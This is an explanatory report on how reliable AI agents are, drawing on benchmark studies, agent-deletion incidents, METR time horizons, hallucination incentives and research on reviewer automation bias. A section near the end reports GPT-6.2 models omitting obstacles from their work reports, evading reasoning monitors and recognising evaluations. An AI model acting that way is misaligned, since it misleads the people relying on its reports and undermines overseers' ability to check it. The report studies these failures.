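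On the difficult programming tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (November 2026), the two best models had similar averages. Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit in 26.6% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4%. Over five runs, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, but every time on only nine. GPT-6 Astra earned it at least once on 36 tasks and every time on 15. A programmer who can test several attempts and keep the best one might prefer Claude Opus 5.5, but someone who needs the first attempt to work might prefer GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.1 had the most variable results on individual tasks, but its overall score varied the least from run to run because better results on some tasks offset worse results on others.

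### What improved and what didn't

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that 24 months of model releases brought large gains in accuracy but only small gains in reliability. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Agents tended to take similar kinds of actions on each run, but in a different order.

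Rewording the instructions reduced accuracy more than most of the other changes did. The agents' scores for this on the dashboard range from 0.76 to 0.96, so the most sensitive agent lost about a quarter of its accuracy when a request was reworded without changing its meaning. The effect was stronger on GAIA than on τ-bench. An agent that misreads a GAIA question can run the wrong web search, whereas an airline agent on τ-bench has only a few actions to choose from.

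Recent models broke fewer rules, and most of their violations were of low or moderate severity, although wrong charges and refunds remained common. Their confidence also matched their average success rate more closely. Discrimination, which measures how well confidence separates successes from failures, improved less and sometimes got worse on GAIA. The most accurate agent on the dashboard succeeds 80% of the time, but its discrimination score is 0.54, and guessing would give 0.5. Its confidence is therefore nearly useless for deciding which results to check.

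Twelve of the 15 agents also kept at least 95% of their normal accuracy in the tool-fault test. The test used a fault rate of 0.2, but in the published pseudocode the testing software retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success on successive tries. Only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) therefore end in an error that the agent has to handle. The result shows that agents can handle an occasional error, but not that they would cope with a long outage.

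The size of the overall gain in reliability depends partly on the scale used. The dashboard's scores run from 0.69, for the least accurate agent, to 0.87. That difference of 0.18 cuts the shortfall from a perfect score by 58%, from 0.31 to 0.13. Between the same two agents, the failure rate falls by 70%, from 83.3% to 25.4%. Reliability still lags behind accuracy by this measure, but by less than the raw scores suggest. Robustness, which makes up a third of the overall score, also had little room to improve, because even the weakest agent scored 0.92 on it.

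### Would more capable agents be reliable anyway?

An agent that never failed would be perfectly consistent and could be fully confident in every answer. Some people therefore argue that there is no need to measure reliability separately, because agents will become more reliable as models become more capable.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only at or near perfect accuracy, and that today's agents are far from it on realistic tasks. Below that level, two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways, one on the same tasks every time and the other unpredictably. The programming results for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra lend some support to this argument, although the results come from a different study.

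In their summary, Rabanser and colleagues say that reliability would stop being a separate concern for agents working alone in high-stakes settings once accuracy reached 99.9% to 99.999%. They don't think agents based on language models are on track to reach that level. They acknowledge that the current trend, extended in a straight line, would reach perfect reliability in about three years. But they expect progress to slow, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They present this as a judgment rather than a finding, and two years of data aren't enough to settle it.

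The study has other limits. It used two benchmarks and one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each. A better scaffold might make the same model more reliable. An AI model judged the safety violations and could have made mistakes. Where a model allowed it, the team turned off a setting that adds randomness to the output, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent. As of late November 2026, the dashboard had no models newer than those in the paper.

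Rabanser and colleagues also say that their metrics could have revealed the weakness behind the Replit deletion before release. This seems optimistic. Five runs of 26 airline tasks make 130 runs, which is enough to find common weaknesses but too few to reliably find the rare ones that a company also needs protection from. If an agent made a catastrophic deletion once in 10,000 tasks, a test of that size would have about a 1% chance of catching it. By the rule of three, 130 runs without a deletion would rule out only rates above about 2.3%.

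Some of the study's ideas may still help decide when to deploy an agent. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts similar metrics and recommends setting a minimum result for each before testing begins. It keeps the metrics separate, so an agent couldn't make up for broken rules with high accuracy.

### How often agents do something irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the best available figures. It examined 998,481 tool calls made by customers' agents in late 2025 and early 2026. About 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way.

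The agent was presumably supposed to send most of those emails, so the 0.8% is not a failure rate. No one appears to have published how often agents take irreversible actions by mistake. But small percentages add up over many steps. An agent that makes 100 tool calls in a working session would take 0.8 irreversible actions on average, though these are probably concentrated in certain kinds of work.

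Anthropic had its own model, Claude, classify the calls, and for privacy reasons no person could inspect the underlying data. Claude also saw each call on its own and couldn't always tell a real action from a simulation. Even if it understood a command perfectly, it might misjudge whether the action was reversible. At Railway, deleting a volume was reversible through the website but not through the software interface, and the command didn't show the difference.

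### Why the same mistake can cost minutes or a business

Suppose a company gives its agents 200 tasks a day, and an agent wrongly tries to delete a database in one of every 10,000 tasks. The company will then face such an attempt about once every 50 days. The damage depends on the safeguards the company already has in place.

- If the agent's token covers only a test copy, someone spends a few minutes making a new copy.
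- If the token covers production but deletions take effect after 48 hours, the company loses nothing as long as someone notices within two days.
- If deletions are immediate but the company makes a nightly backup and stores it elsewhere, it loses up to a day of records and however long the restoration takes.
- If the same token can also delete the backups, the company may lose everything.

The failure rate is the same in all four cases, so making the agent more accurate isn't the only way to reduce the harm, and probably not the fastest. Railway changed its deletion rule within days, but nobody knows how to train an agent that never makes a bad guess. Such protections also work when a person or an ordinary script makes the mistake. Abdelwahab notes that Railway's system would have responded the same way to an automated script with the same token.

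Backups and delays are less useful for actions that affect the outside world. A company can restore a deleted customer record, but it can't unsend an email that gave one customer's medical details to another, and it may not be able to recover a payment. For those actions, a spending limit or a person's approval has to be in place before the agent acts.

Approval takes time, and people give it less carefully or less often as they get used to an agent. In Anthropic's coding product, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users who have run 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users, which suggests that they have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. People appeared to be involved in a smaller share of tool calls on the most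 complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest (87%).

A person watching an agent can stop a mistake only if they have time to react. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science, so even an attentive user would probably have been too late. Railway has since added a delay that would have given the same user two days.

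## How accuracy falls as tasks get longer or harder

In Anthropic's data, people took part in a smaller share of agents' actions on complex tasks than on simple ones. This is more worrying because agents do worse on long, hard tasks than on short, easy ones. An experiment can show how steeply their success falls only if it raises the length or difficulty in steps.

### Measuring difficulty in human hours

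METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person takes to do it. It pays professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours, because agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

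Horizons have grown quickly. GPT-4, from 2023, had a horizon of about 4 minutes, and GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes in August 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 was at about 12 hours by early 2026. METR published its latest update on November 20, 2026, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of such tasks is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

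The exact figures are much less certain than the trend. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR (2026) also didn't know precisely how long those tasks were, because in January it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. The November update added longer tasks.

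*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to see how much errors in the human times could matter. If all those times were off in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from each other, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

A 50% success rate is an odd standard for a professional who wants to delegate work. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) puts at only 25 minutes for GPT-5. That is more than four fifths shorter than the model's 50% horizon. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

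Most of METR's tasks involve programming, machine learning or cybersecurity, and software can score the results. Work that takes judgment can be harder for AI even if it takes people no longer. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A model's time horizon of a work week in software is therefore weak evidence of the length of legal or medical tasks it could handle.

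### A half-life for agents

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for the shape of METR's results. Suppose task length is measured by the time a human would need, and an agent has the same small chance in every minute of making a mistake that makes it fail the task. Its success rate then falls exponentially as tasks get longer. If h is the half-life, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, then its chance of completing a task of length t is 2^(−t/h), and the longest task it can complete with probability p is h × log₂(1/p).

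For an agent with a half-life of 10 hours, that gives:

| Success rate required | Longest task, in human working time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours |
| 99% | 9 minutes |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds |

If the half-life is 40 hours, about a work week, each of these task lengths is four times as long, so the agent could do 35-minute tasks with 99% reliability. An agent with a long time horizon can still be only modestly reliable on tasks that take an afternoon.

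The half-life model is a useful but rough rule of thumb. For GPT-5, it predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, well above METR's estimate of 25. This comparison doesn't settle how well the model fits, because METR's estimate also comes from a fitted curve, with a different shape, rather than from counting successes on 25-minute tasks. The relative gap between the two curves grows as the required success rate rises. At 99%, the half-life model gives GPT-5 a horizon of about two minutes, while extending METR's curve gives about half a minute.

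*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed results for 26 AI models on 228 METR tasks. It used the data to estimate how difficulty rises with human time, instead of assuming a straight line on METR's scale. Difficulty was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. This conflicts with a constant risk per minute, under which an agent that succeeds on 95% of 2-minute tasks should succeed on only 46% of 30-minute tasks (0.95¹⁵). The flat stretch may reflect the particular tasks METR had in that range. Even so, it means that raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was a smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

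The half-life model also treats every mistake as fatal. An agent that notices and repairs 90% of its mistakes has a tenth as many fatal ones as an agent that repairs none, so its half-life is ten times as long. Raising the repair rate from 90% to 95% doubles the half-life. Better recovery might explain some of the rapid growth in horizons, even if agents make nearly as many mistakes as before.

A person can catch and correct errors that the agent doesn't. Suppose an agent with a ten-hour half-life is given a ten-hour task in ten one-hour pieces, and gets each piece right 93% of the time. If nobody checks the pieces, the chance that all ten are right is still 50%. If someone checks each piece and has the agent redo the bad ones, the agent can finish the whole task with about 7% more work. This requires the checker to recognize every error and the agent to be able to get each piece right on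 another try.

### Twenty edits to one document

Long office tasks often involve many small changes to the same file. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tests what happens to the file, using 310 test cases built from real documents in 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography, fiction and music notation. Most documents were a few thousand words long.

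The study paired each edit with an instruction that reverses it, so it didn't need human graders. For example, the model first has to split a charity's ledger into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back into a single ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any difference is damage. Each test ran ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, on the same document.

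Software for each field compares the final document with the original. For a recipe, it checks the ingredients, steps and tips separately, ignores a change from 200 grams to 0.2 kilograms, and heavily penalizes a change from 200 grams of butter to 800. The score therefore reflects changes in content, and 75% doesn't mean that a quarter of the words are missing.

Laban and colleagues tested 19 models. The table shows six of them, with the average score after 2, 10 and 20 edits, and the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more.

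| Model | 2 edits | 10 edits | 20 edits | Runs with a large loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 72% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96% |

The best three models lost 25% on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50%. Results varied greatly by field. Seventeen of the 19 models could edit Python code with almost no damage, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro kept its score at 98% or higher in only 11 of the 52 fields. These models date from April 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better, since the tested version of GPT-4o came out only 16 months before GPT-5.4.

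Scores fell further on longer documents. GPT-5.4 ended at 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and 59.9% on documents ten times as long. It finished about three points lower when it had tools for running code and editing files, although Laban and colleagues tested only a basic setup. In a longer test of 100 edits, GPT-5.4's average score fell below 60% and was still declining at the end.

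The averages fall smoothly, but most individual documents came through some round trips nearly intact and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. These large losses account for over 80% of the damage for every model. From the published figures, a GPT-5.4 document with any large losses lost about 42 points to them in total, and a Gemini 3.1 Pro document lost about 43. Gemini's average is better because fewer of its documents had large losses.

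The test is harsher than ordinary office work in some ways. Few people ask for 20 major reorganizations of a file without looking at it. Each edit also took place in a new session, so the model could not compare its work with the original and had little chance of repairing earlier mistakes. But an office that passes a file from one AI session to the next creates similar conditions.

The half-life model overstates the decline here, even though the low chance of recovery should make it fit well. GPT-5.4 had a large loss in 13.9% of runs by the end of the first round trip. If that risk had stayed the same, 78% of runs would have had one by the tenth, but 55% did. This is probably because the documents most prone to loss fail early, leaving those less prone to it. Most cases also had fewer than ten different edits, so a document that had survived an edit once often faced the same one again.

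### When the risk rises with length

Failure rates can also rise faster than task length. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (Kutomanov, 2026) summarizes an earlier study in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, translated code between programming languages. The model left out substantial fragments from 1.67% of excerpts shorter than 200 lines and 47.4% of excerpts about 700 lines long. If the risk per line were constant, roughly 6% to 11% of the longer excerpts would have had omissions. With only two lengths to compare, we can't tell whether the rate climbed steadily between them or jumped at some point, but testing only short excerpts would have badly underestimated the problem.

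Easy tests can also hide differences between models. In Laban and colleagues' test, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had nearly the same score after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20. Kutomanov describes a similar result for two newer models on programming tasks. GLM-5.3 solved 49% of the tasks and Kimi K3 solved 48% when they could work without interruption, but these rates fell to 43% and 34.5% when they had to switch between unfinished tasks.

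### A ladder of disturbances

A task can also get harder without getting longer. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) turned 100 grade-school math problems into 4,473 altered versions at five levels of severity. Six types of alteration left the right answer unchanged: rewording, typos, odd formatting, irrelevant sentences, extra background and conflicting instructions. At higher levels, typos become more frequent and conflicting instructions become more forceful, from a mild "perhaps" or "consider" to a supposed administrator's order to override the task.

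The study tested o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Phi-4-mini. All four date from 2024 or 2025, so their scores shouldn't be taken as a guide to current products. The stronger models handled rewording, typos and formatting well. GPT-4o mini failed on some kinds of added context that Gemini 2.5 Flash handled easily, and all four eventually failed on conflicting instructions. The level of difficulty at which a model failed depended on what made the problem harder.

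Golsefid says a model has reached its "collapse point" when its accuracy drops below 80% of its score on the unaltered problems. This is convenient for comparing models, but a model can reach its collapse point through a steady decline. For example, a model that starts at 95% and loses five percentage points at each level would reach it at level four, where its accuracy of 75% is below the threshold of 76%.

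The seventh type of alteration makes a problem unanswerable, so the model should decline to answer or point out what is wrong. The models reliably did so when essential information was missing or the problem cited made-up evidence. They did poorly when the premise was impossible, typically calculating an answer anyway. Such a problem might ask how many eggs remain after a baker with 12 eggs uses 15.

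Golsefid points out that the five levels, which run from missing information at level one to impossible premises at level five, are different kinds of question, not increasing amounts of the same difficulty. A sharp drop in a model's score after several levels therefore would not show an abrupt failure after a small change in conditions. The results do expose a weakness in abstention, since a confident answer to an impossible question is a silent failure.

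### Smooth averages and sudden failures

Suppose software reviews 100 kinds of contract, handling each kind perfectly up to a certain length and failing completely beyond it. If those limits are spread evenly from 1 to 100 pages, average accuracy falls by one percentage point per page. The average would look like graceful degradation, but a lawyer with a 60-page lease would get either a perfect review or a useless one.

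In METR's data, much of the smooth decline in GPT-5's average success rate came from a growing share of tasks it couldn't do at all. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, the agent succeeded in all six runs on about a third of the tasks, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every task of a given length carried the same risk of failure, as the half-life model assumes, only about 3% to 7% of these tasks would have had the same result in all six runs.

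Retrying a task or checking the work after each stage can fix random failures, as in the ten-hour example, but neither helps when the agent can't do the task. METR's figures suggest that users will meet both kinds of failure on tasks near the agent's time horizon, without knowing in advance which tasks the agent can't do.

A company that gives an agent thousands of varied tasks can still plan around the average result, because the good and bad results balance out. Someone with one important document can't rely on that average, and an early check may be falsely reassuring. In Laban and colleagues' test, 86% of GPT-5.4's runs had no large loss in the first two edits, but more than half had one by the twentieth.

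## Whether anyone notices the failure

Users who can't predict which tasks an AI system will fail need a way to find out afterwards. The system may warn them by showing low confidence, declining to answer or reporting a problem. Otherwise a person has to find the error, and the earlier cases give reason to doubt that anyone will. Lawyers have filed briefs without opening the cited decisions, and doctors left about 15% of one AI scribe's drafts unedited.

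### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. The researchers, three of whom worked at OpenAI, trace such answers to two stages of training.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. It can pick up spelling rules from many examples, but no rule connects a person to a birthday. Kalai and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the error rate on facts like these should be at least the share of them that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

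Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage it. They give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." A guess with probability p of being right therefore scores p points on average, while declining to answer scores 0. A model that guessed randomly at 1,000 people's birthdays would score about 3 points and produce about 997 false statements. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining. The tenth could give partial credit, but under its scoring guide an honest "I don't know" might still score lower than an answer containing a fabrication.

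Their remedy is to penalize wrong answers and put the penalty in the instructions. Suppose a model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (The paper prints 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

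How a test is scored can reverse a ranking. OpenAI's blog post about the paper compares two of the company's 2025 models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Points per 100 questions, no penalty | Points per 100 questions, 1-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

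On a leaderboard that counts only right answers, o4-mini wins, although it gives almost three times as many wrong ones.

The complaint has continued with newer models. In November, the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 reported in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026) that GPT-6.2 had excellent official scores but developers who tried it complained of more hallucinations. Such complaints don't give a failure rate. Even a measured rise in that rate would need to be broken down as in the table, because a model that stops declining hard questions can give both more wrong answers and more right ones.

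Incentives may not be the whole explanation. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes two others. One is that people who rate answers during training prefer those that agree with them. The other is a mathematical proof that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. But the proof defines hallucination as any mismatch with the correct output, which seems to include "I don't know," so it doesn't rule out a model that declines when it is likely to be wrong. There is also evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty.

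Connecting a model to a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess either. When the search finds nothing, a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers still rewards guessing.

### Confidence ratings that hardly vary

An internal signal is useful only if it reaches the user. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, which the chapter on ChatGPT Health also mentioned, each chatbot had to rate its confidence. Of the 1,665 ratings, 95.6% were "high," including all 23 for emergencies in which a chatbot recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

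The chatbots chose the wrong level of urgency in 786 cases, nearly half of the total. All but about 73 of their confidence ratings were high, so at least 700 of the wrong answers must have come with high confidence. Of the 786 errors, 763 recommended more urgent care than necessary, and the other 23 were dangerous because they recommended less. A clinic that had a nurse review only the answers without a high confidence rating would have sent her about 73 cases, and none of the 23 dangerous ones.

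These were written test cases, each presented in a single message, and the newest chatbot dates from March 2026. The result also covers only the confidence a chatbot states in words when asked, so the underlying models may have contained a better signal.

### Rewarding a safe stop

If models guess because of how they are rewarded, changing the reward should reduce guessing. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in October in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. They gave a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error, and c, a value between 0 and 1, for a fallback such as declining to answer, undoing changes or handing the task to someone else.

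Attempting a task with probability p of success scores p on average, and falling back always scores c, so attempting is better only when p is greater than c. If c is 0.8, a model should answer only if it has more than an 80% chance of being right. This is the same rule as Kalai and colleagues' on a different scale. Adding t/(1 − t) to each of their three scores and then multiplying by 1 − t gives 1, t and 0.

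The obvious way to train on this reward often failed. In a maze game, a small neural network could try to reach a goal or take an easy path to a safe square, which earned a fallback reward. When the fallback reward was 0.1, the network stopped using the safe square. When it was 0.3 or more, the network quickly learned to go there every time. The network reached the goal in only about a fifth of its attempts at the start of this training, so a guaranteed 0.3 was worth more than trying, and once it always chose the safe square, it had no successes to learn from.

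Arora and colleagues instead trained models to maximize (1 − c) × log(probability of success) + c × log(1 − probability of error). The logarithm gives more weight to improvements when success is rare. Raising the chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2% adds only 0.001 to the average reward, but it adds as much to the logarithm as raising the chance from 40% to 80%.

The formula also makes the threshold gradual. If a model's chance of solving a particular problem is fixed at p, the best policy is still to answer every time when p is at least c, but when p is lower, it is to answer in a fraction (1 − c)/(1 − p) of attempts. With p at 50% and c at 0.8, the model would answer 40% of the time. This keeps the model practicing on hard problems, but it also allows some of the errors that a strict rule would prevent.

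Arora and colleagues' most striking result came from the AIME, a difficult US mathematics contest for school students. They trained one model at five levels of caution, each with its own instruction. The model was wrong 79.1% of the time when told to be very optimistic and always attempt an answer, and 8.9% of the time when told to be careful and avoid guessing. Its success rate was only 3.1 percentage points lower with the careful instruction.

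If the optimistic setting almost never declined to answer, its success rate was about 21%. The careful setting would then have been right on about 18% of the problems, wrong on 9%, and declined the other 73%. The share of answers that were right rose from about one in five to two in three. A user would still need to check those answers and solve most of the problems another way.

Some of the caution carried over to other subjects. On a test of unanswerable questions in fields such as history and medicine, the model's score for declining the right questions rose from 0.47 at c = 0.2 to 0.68 at c = 0.8. A standard version of a similar model scored 0.59.

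Falling back doesn't always mean fewer successes. Arora and colleagues also trained a language model to play Minesweeper, where revealing a mine ends the game. They counted a game as a fallback if the model avoided every mine but didn't finish the puzzle.

| Reward for fallback | Puzzles solved | Games ended by a mine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 17.0% |
| 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% |
| 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% |
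| 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% |

Without a fallback reward, errors became much more common late in the game. By then, a safe move that left the puzzle unfinished earned no reward, while a gamble might still win. An agent near the end of a long office task could face the same incentive if its training rewarded only completed tasks.

The experiments are good evidence that guessing depends on the reward. They are weaker evidence about commercial products, because the language models had only 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is very small by current standards. Arora and colleagues lacked the computing power to test coding agents or long tasks. The safe fallback is also obvious in a maze or a math problem, but an agent halfway through moving a company's records to a new database may do more harm by stopping than by continuing.

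### Obstacles missing from the report

An agent can also fail silently by leaving a problem out of its report. Suppose a company asks an agent to total a year's invoices, and the file for March is missing. If the agent says so, someone can find the file. If it totals the other 11 months and reports that the job is done, the company may use the wrong figure in its tax return.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, reports that both models performed about as well as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most of the company's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI found that adding instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

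It is encouraging that an instruction helps, because this suggests that the models can recognize an obstacle and report it. But it also means that the warning depends partly on the product, so a company that builds its own agent on the same model would have to write and test similar instructions itself.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception." But an omission can mislead without being deliberate, and the company with 11 months of invoices has the wrong total either way. A second system that monitors the model's written reasoning may not catch the omission. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) points to OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading such monitoring in some tests. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated, so its behavior in tests may be a poorer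 guide to its behavior at work.

### Professionals who get wrong advice

When the system gives no warning, everything depends on the person. Researchers can test how well people check by planting errors in AI advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of how errors in AI advice affect doctors' diagnoses. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others.

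If the errors affected only the three cases in which they appeared, the doctors' scores on those cases fell by about 23 points. The training didn't stop the errors from misleading them, though the trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without it. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether wrong advice was worse than no advice.

In a simulation, Biro and colleagues, who also tested AI scribes, had 20 primary care doctors answer patients' messages using AI drafts. Four of the 18 drafts contained planted errors. According to *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care* (2025), the doctors missed about two thirds of the errors on average, and only one doctor caught all four. This is worrying for AI scribes too, since reviewing their fluent drafts is much the same task.

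Experience helps radiologists catch wrong suggestions, but one study suggests that it isn't enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for breast scans that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists gave the right rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did so 82% and 46% of the time. The study predates today's AI systems, but it measured how radiologists respond to a wrong suggestion.

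Checking worked better in an experiment with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumor cells in images. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2025) report in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* that AI advice improved the experts' overall performance. The experts abandoned an initially correct estimate because of wrong advice in only 7% of cases. Time pressure didn't make this more common, though it seemed to make the errors worse.

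One likely reason for the difference is that the pathologists had their own estimates to compare with the advice. A doctor who starts from a finished draft has nothing to compare it with unless she works out what the reply should say.

### Why rarer errors are harder to catch

These experiments may make people look more careful than they are at work, because the planted errors were common. The doctors in Pakistan got wrong advice on half of their cases, which gave them good reason to keep looking for errors.

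In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images resembling airport baggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner.

As an AI system improves, it may stop making the obvious errors first, leaving the ones that are harder to spot. Users also check less as they come to trust a system. Anthropic found that experienced users of its coding agent approved more sessions automatically.

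A system that makes fewer errors can still let more of them through if reviewers catch a smaller share. For example, if a new version makes 50 errors where the old one made 100, but the share that reviewers catch falls from 80% to 50%, the number of missed errors rises from 20 to 25.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Errors | Caught | Uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| New version | 20 | 10 | 10 |

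The company's tests would show that the error rate had halved, but its customers would receive 25% more errors. To avoid that increase, reviewers would have to catch at least 60% of the new version's errors. In general, halving the number of errors helps only if people are less than twice as likely as before to miss each one.

Rarity alone probably doesn't often cause such a reversal. In Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, volunteers missed 7% of tools when 50% of images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. That works out to about 35 missed tools per 1,000 images when tools were common and 3 when they were rare. The reversal is more likely when errors fall only modestly and people respond by skimming or not checking at all.

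### Checks that rely less on vigilance

One remedy is for the person to make a judgment before seeing the AI's answer. A doctor who has already written down a diagnosis and a plan will notice where the AI disagrees and can see what it left out. This takes more time than reviewing a draft. It also works only if she reconsiders her plan where the two differ, and many of the doctors who consulted GPT-5.4 in the NOHARM study left its good advice out of their plans.

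Automatic lookup is better for errors that have an exact definition. A program can check whether every cited case exists or every dose is below a safe maximum, and it checks the thousandth output the same way as the first. But it doesn't detect when a brief misdescribes a real case, as in *Leiske v. Kidd*.

Software that checks meaning can look for those errors, but its false alarms become a bigger problem as errors get rarer. Suppose a checker catches 80% of bad outputs and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. With 40 bad outputs per 1,000, it flags 32 bad ones and 48 good ones. With only 4 bad outputs per 1,000, it flags about 3 bad ones and 50 good ones. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong with most flagged outputs may start to dismiss flags without looking.

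A sampling audit won't catch most individual errors, but it can show whether the other checks are working. In the example above, the new version's 10 uncaught errors are 1% of all outputs. By the rule of three, a specialist would have to examine about 300 reviewed outputs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The sample has to be random rather than drawn from complaints, because people complain only about errors that somebody has already noticed.

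A company can also plant known errors among the outputs that its staff review, and remove any that they miss before the outputs reach a customer. Airports do something similar with software that inserts images of weapons into baggage scans. If the staff catch 40 of 50 planted errors, the company can estimate that they catch about 80% of errors of that kind, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 66% to 90%. The estimate will be too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than the ones the system makes. Planting errors also makes errors more common, which gives reviewers a reason to keep looking.

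## When a failure rate is acceptable

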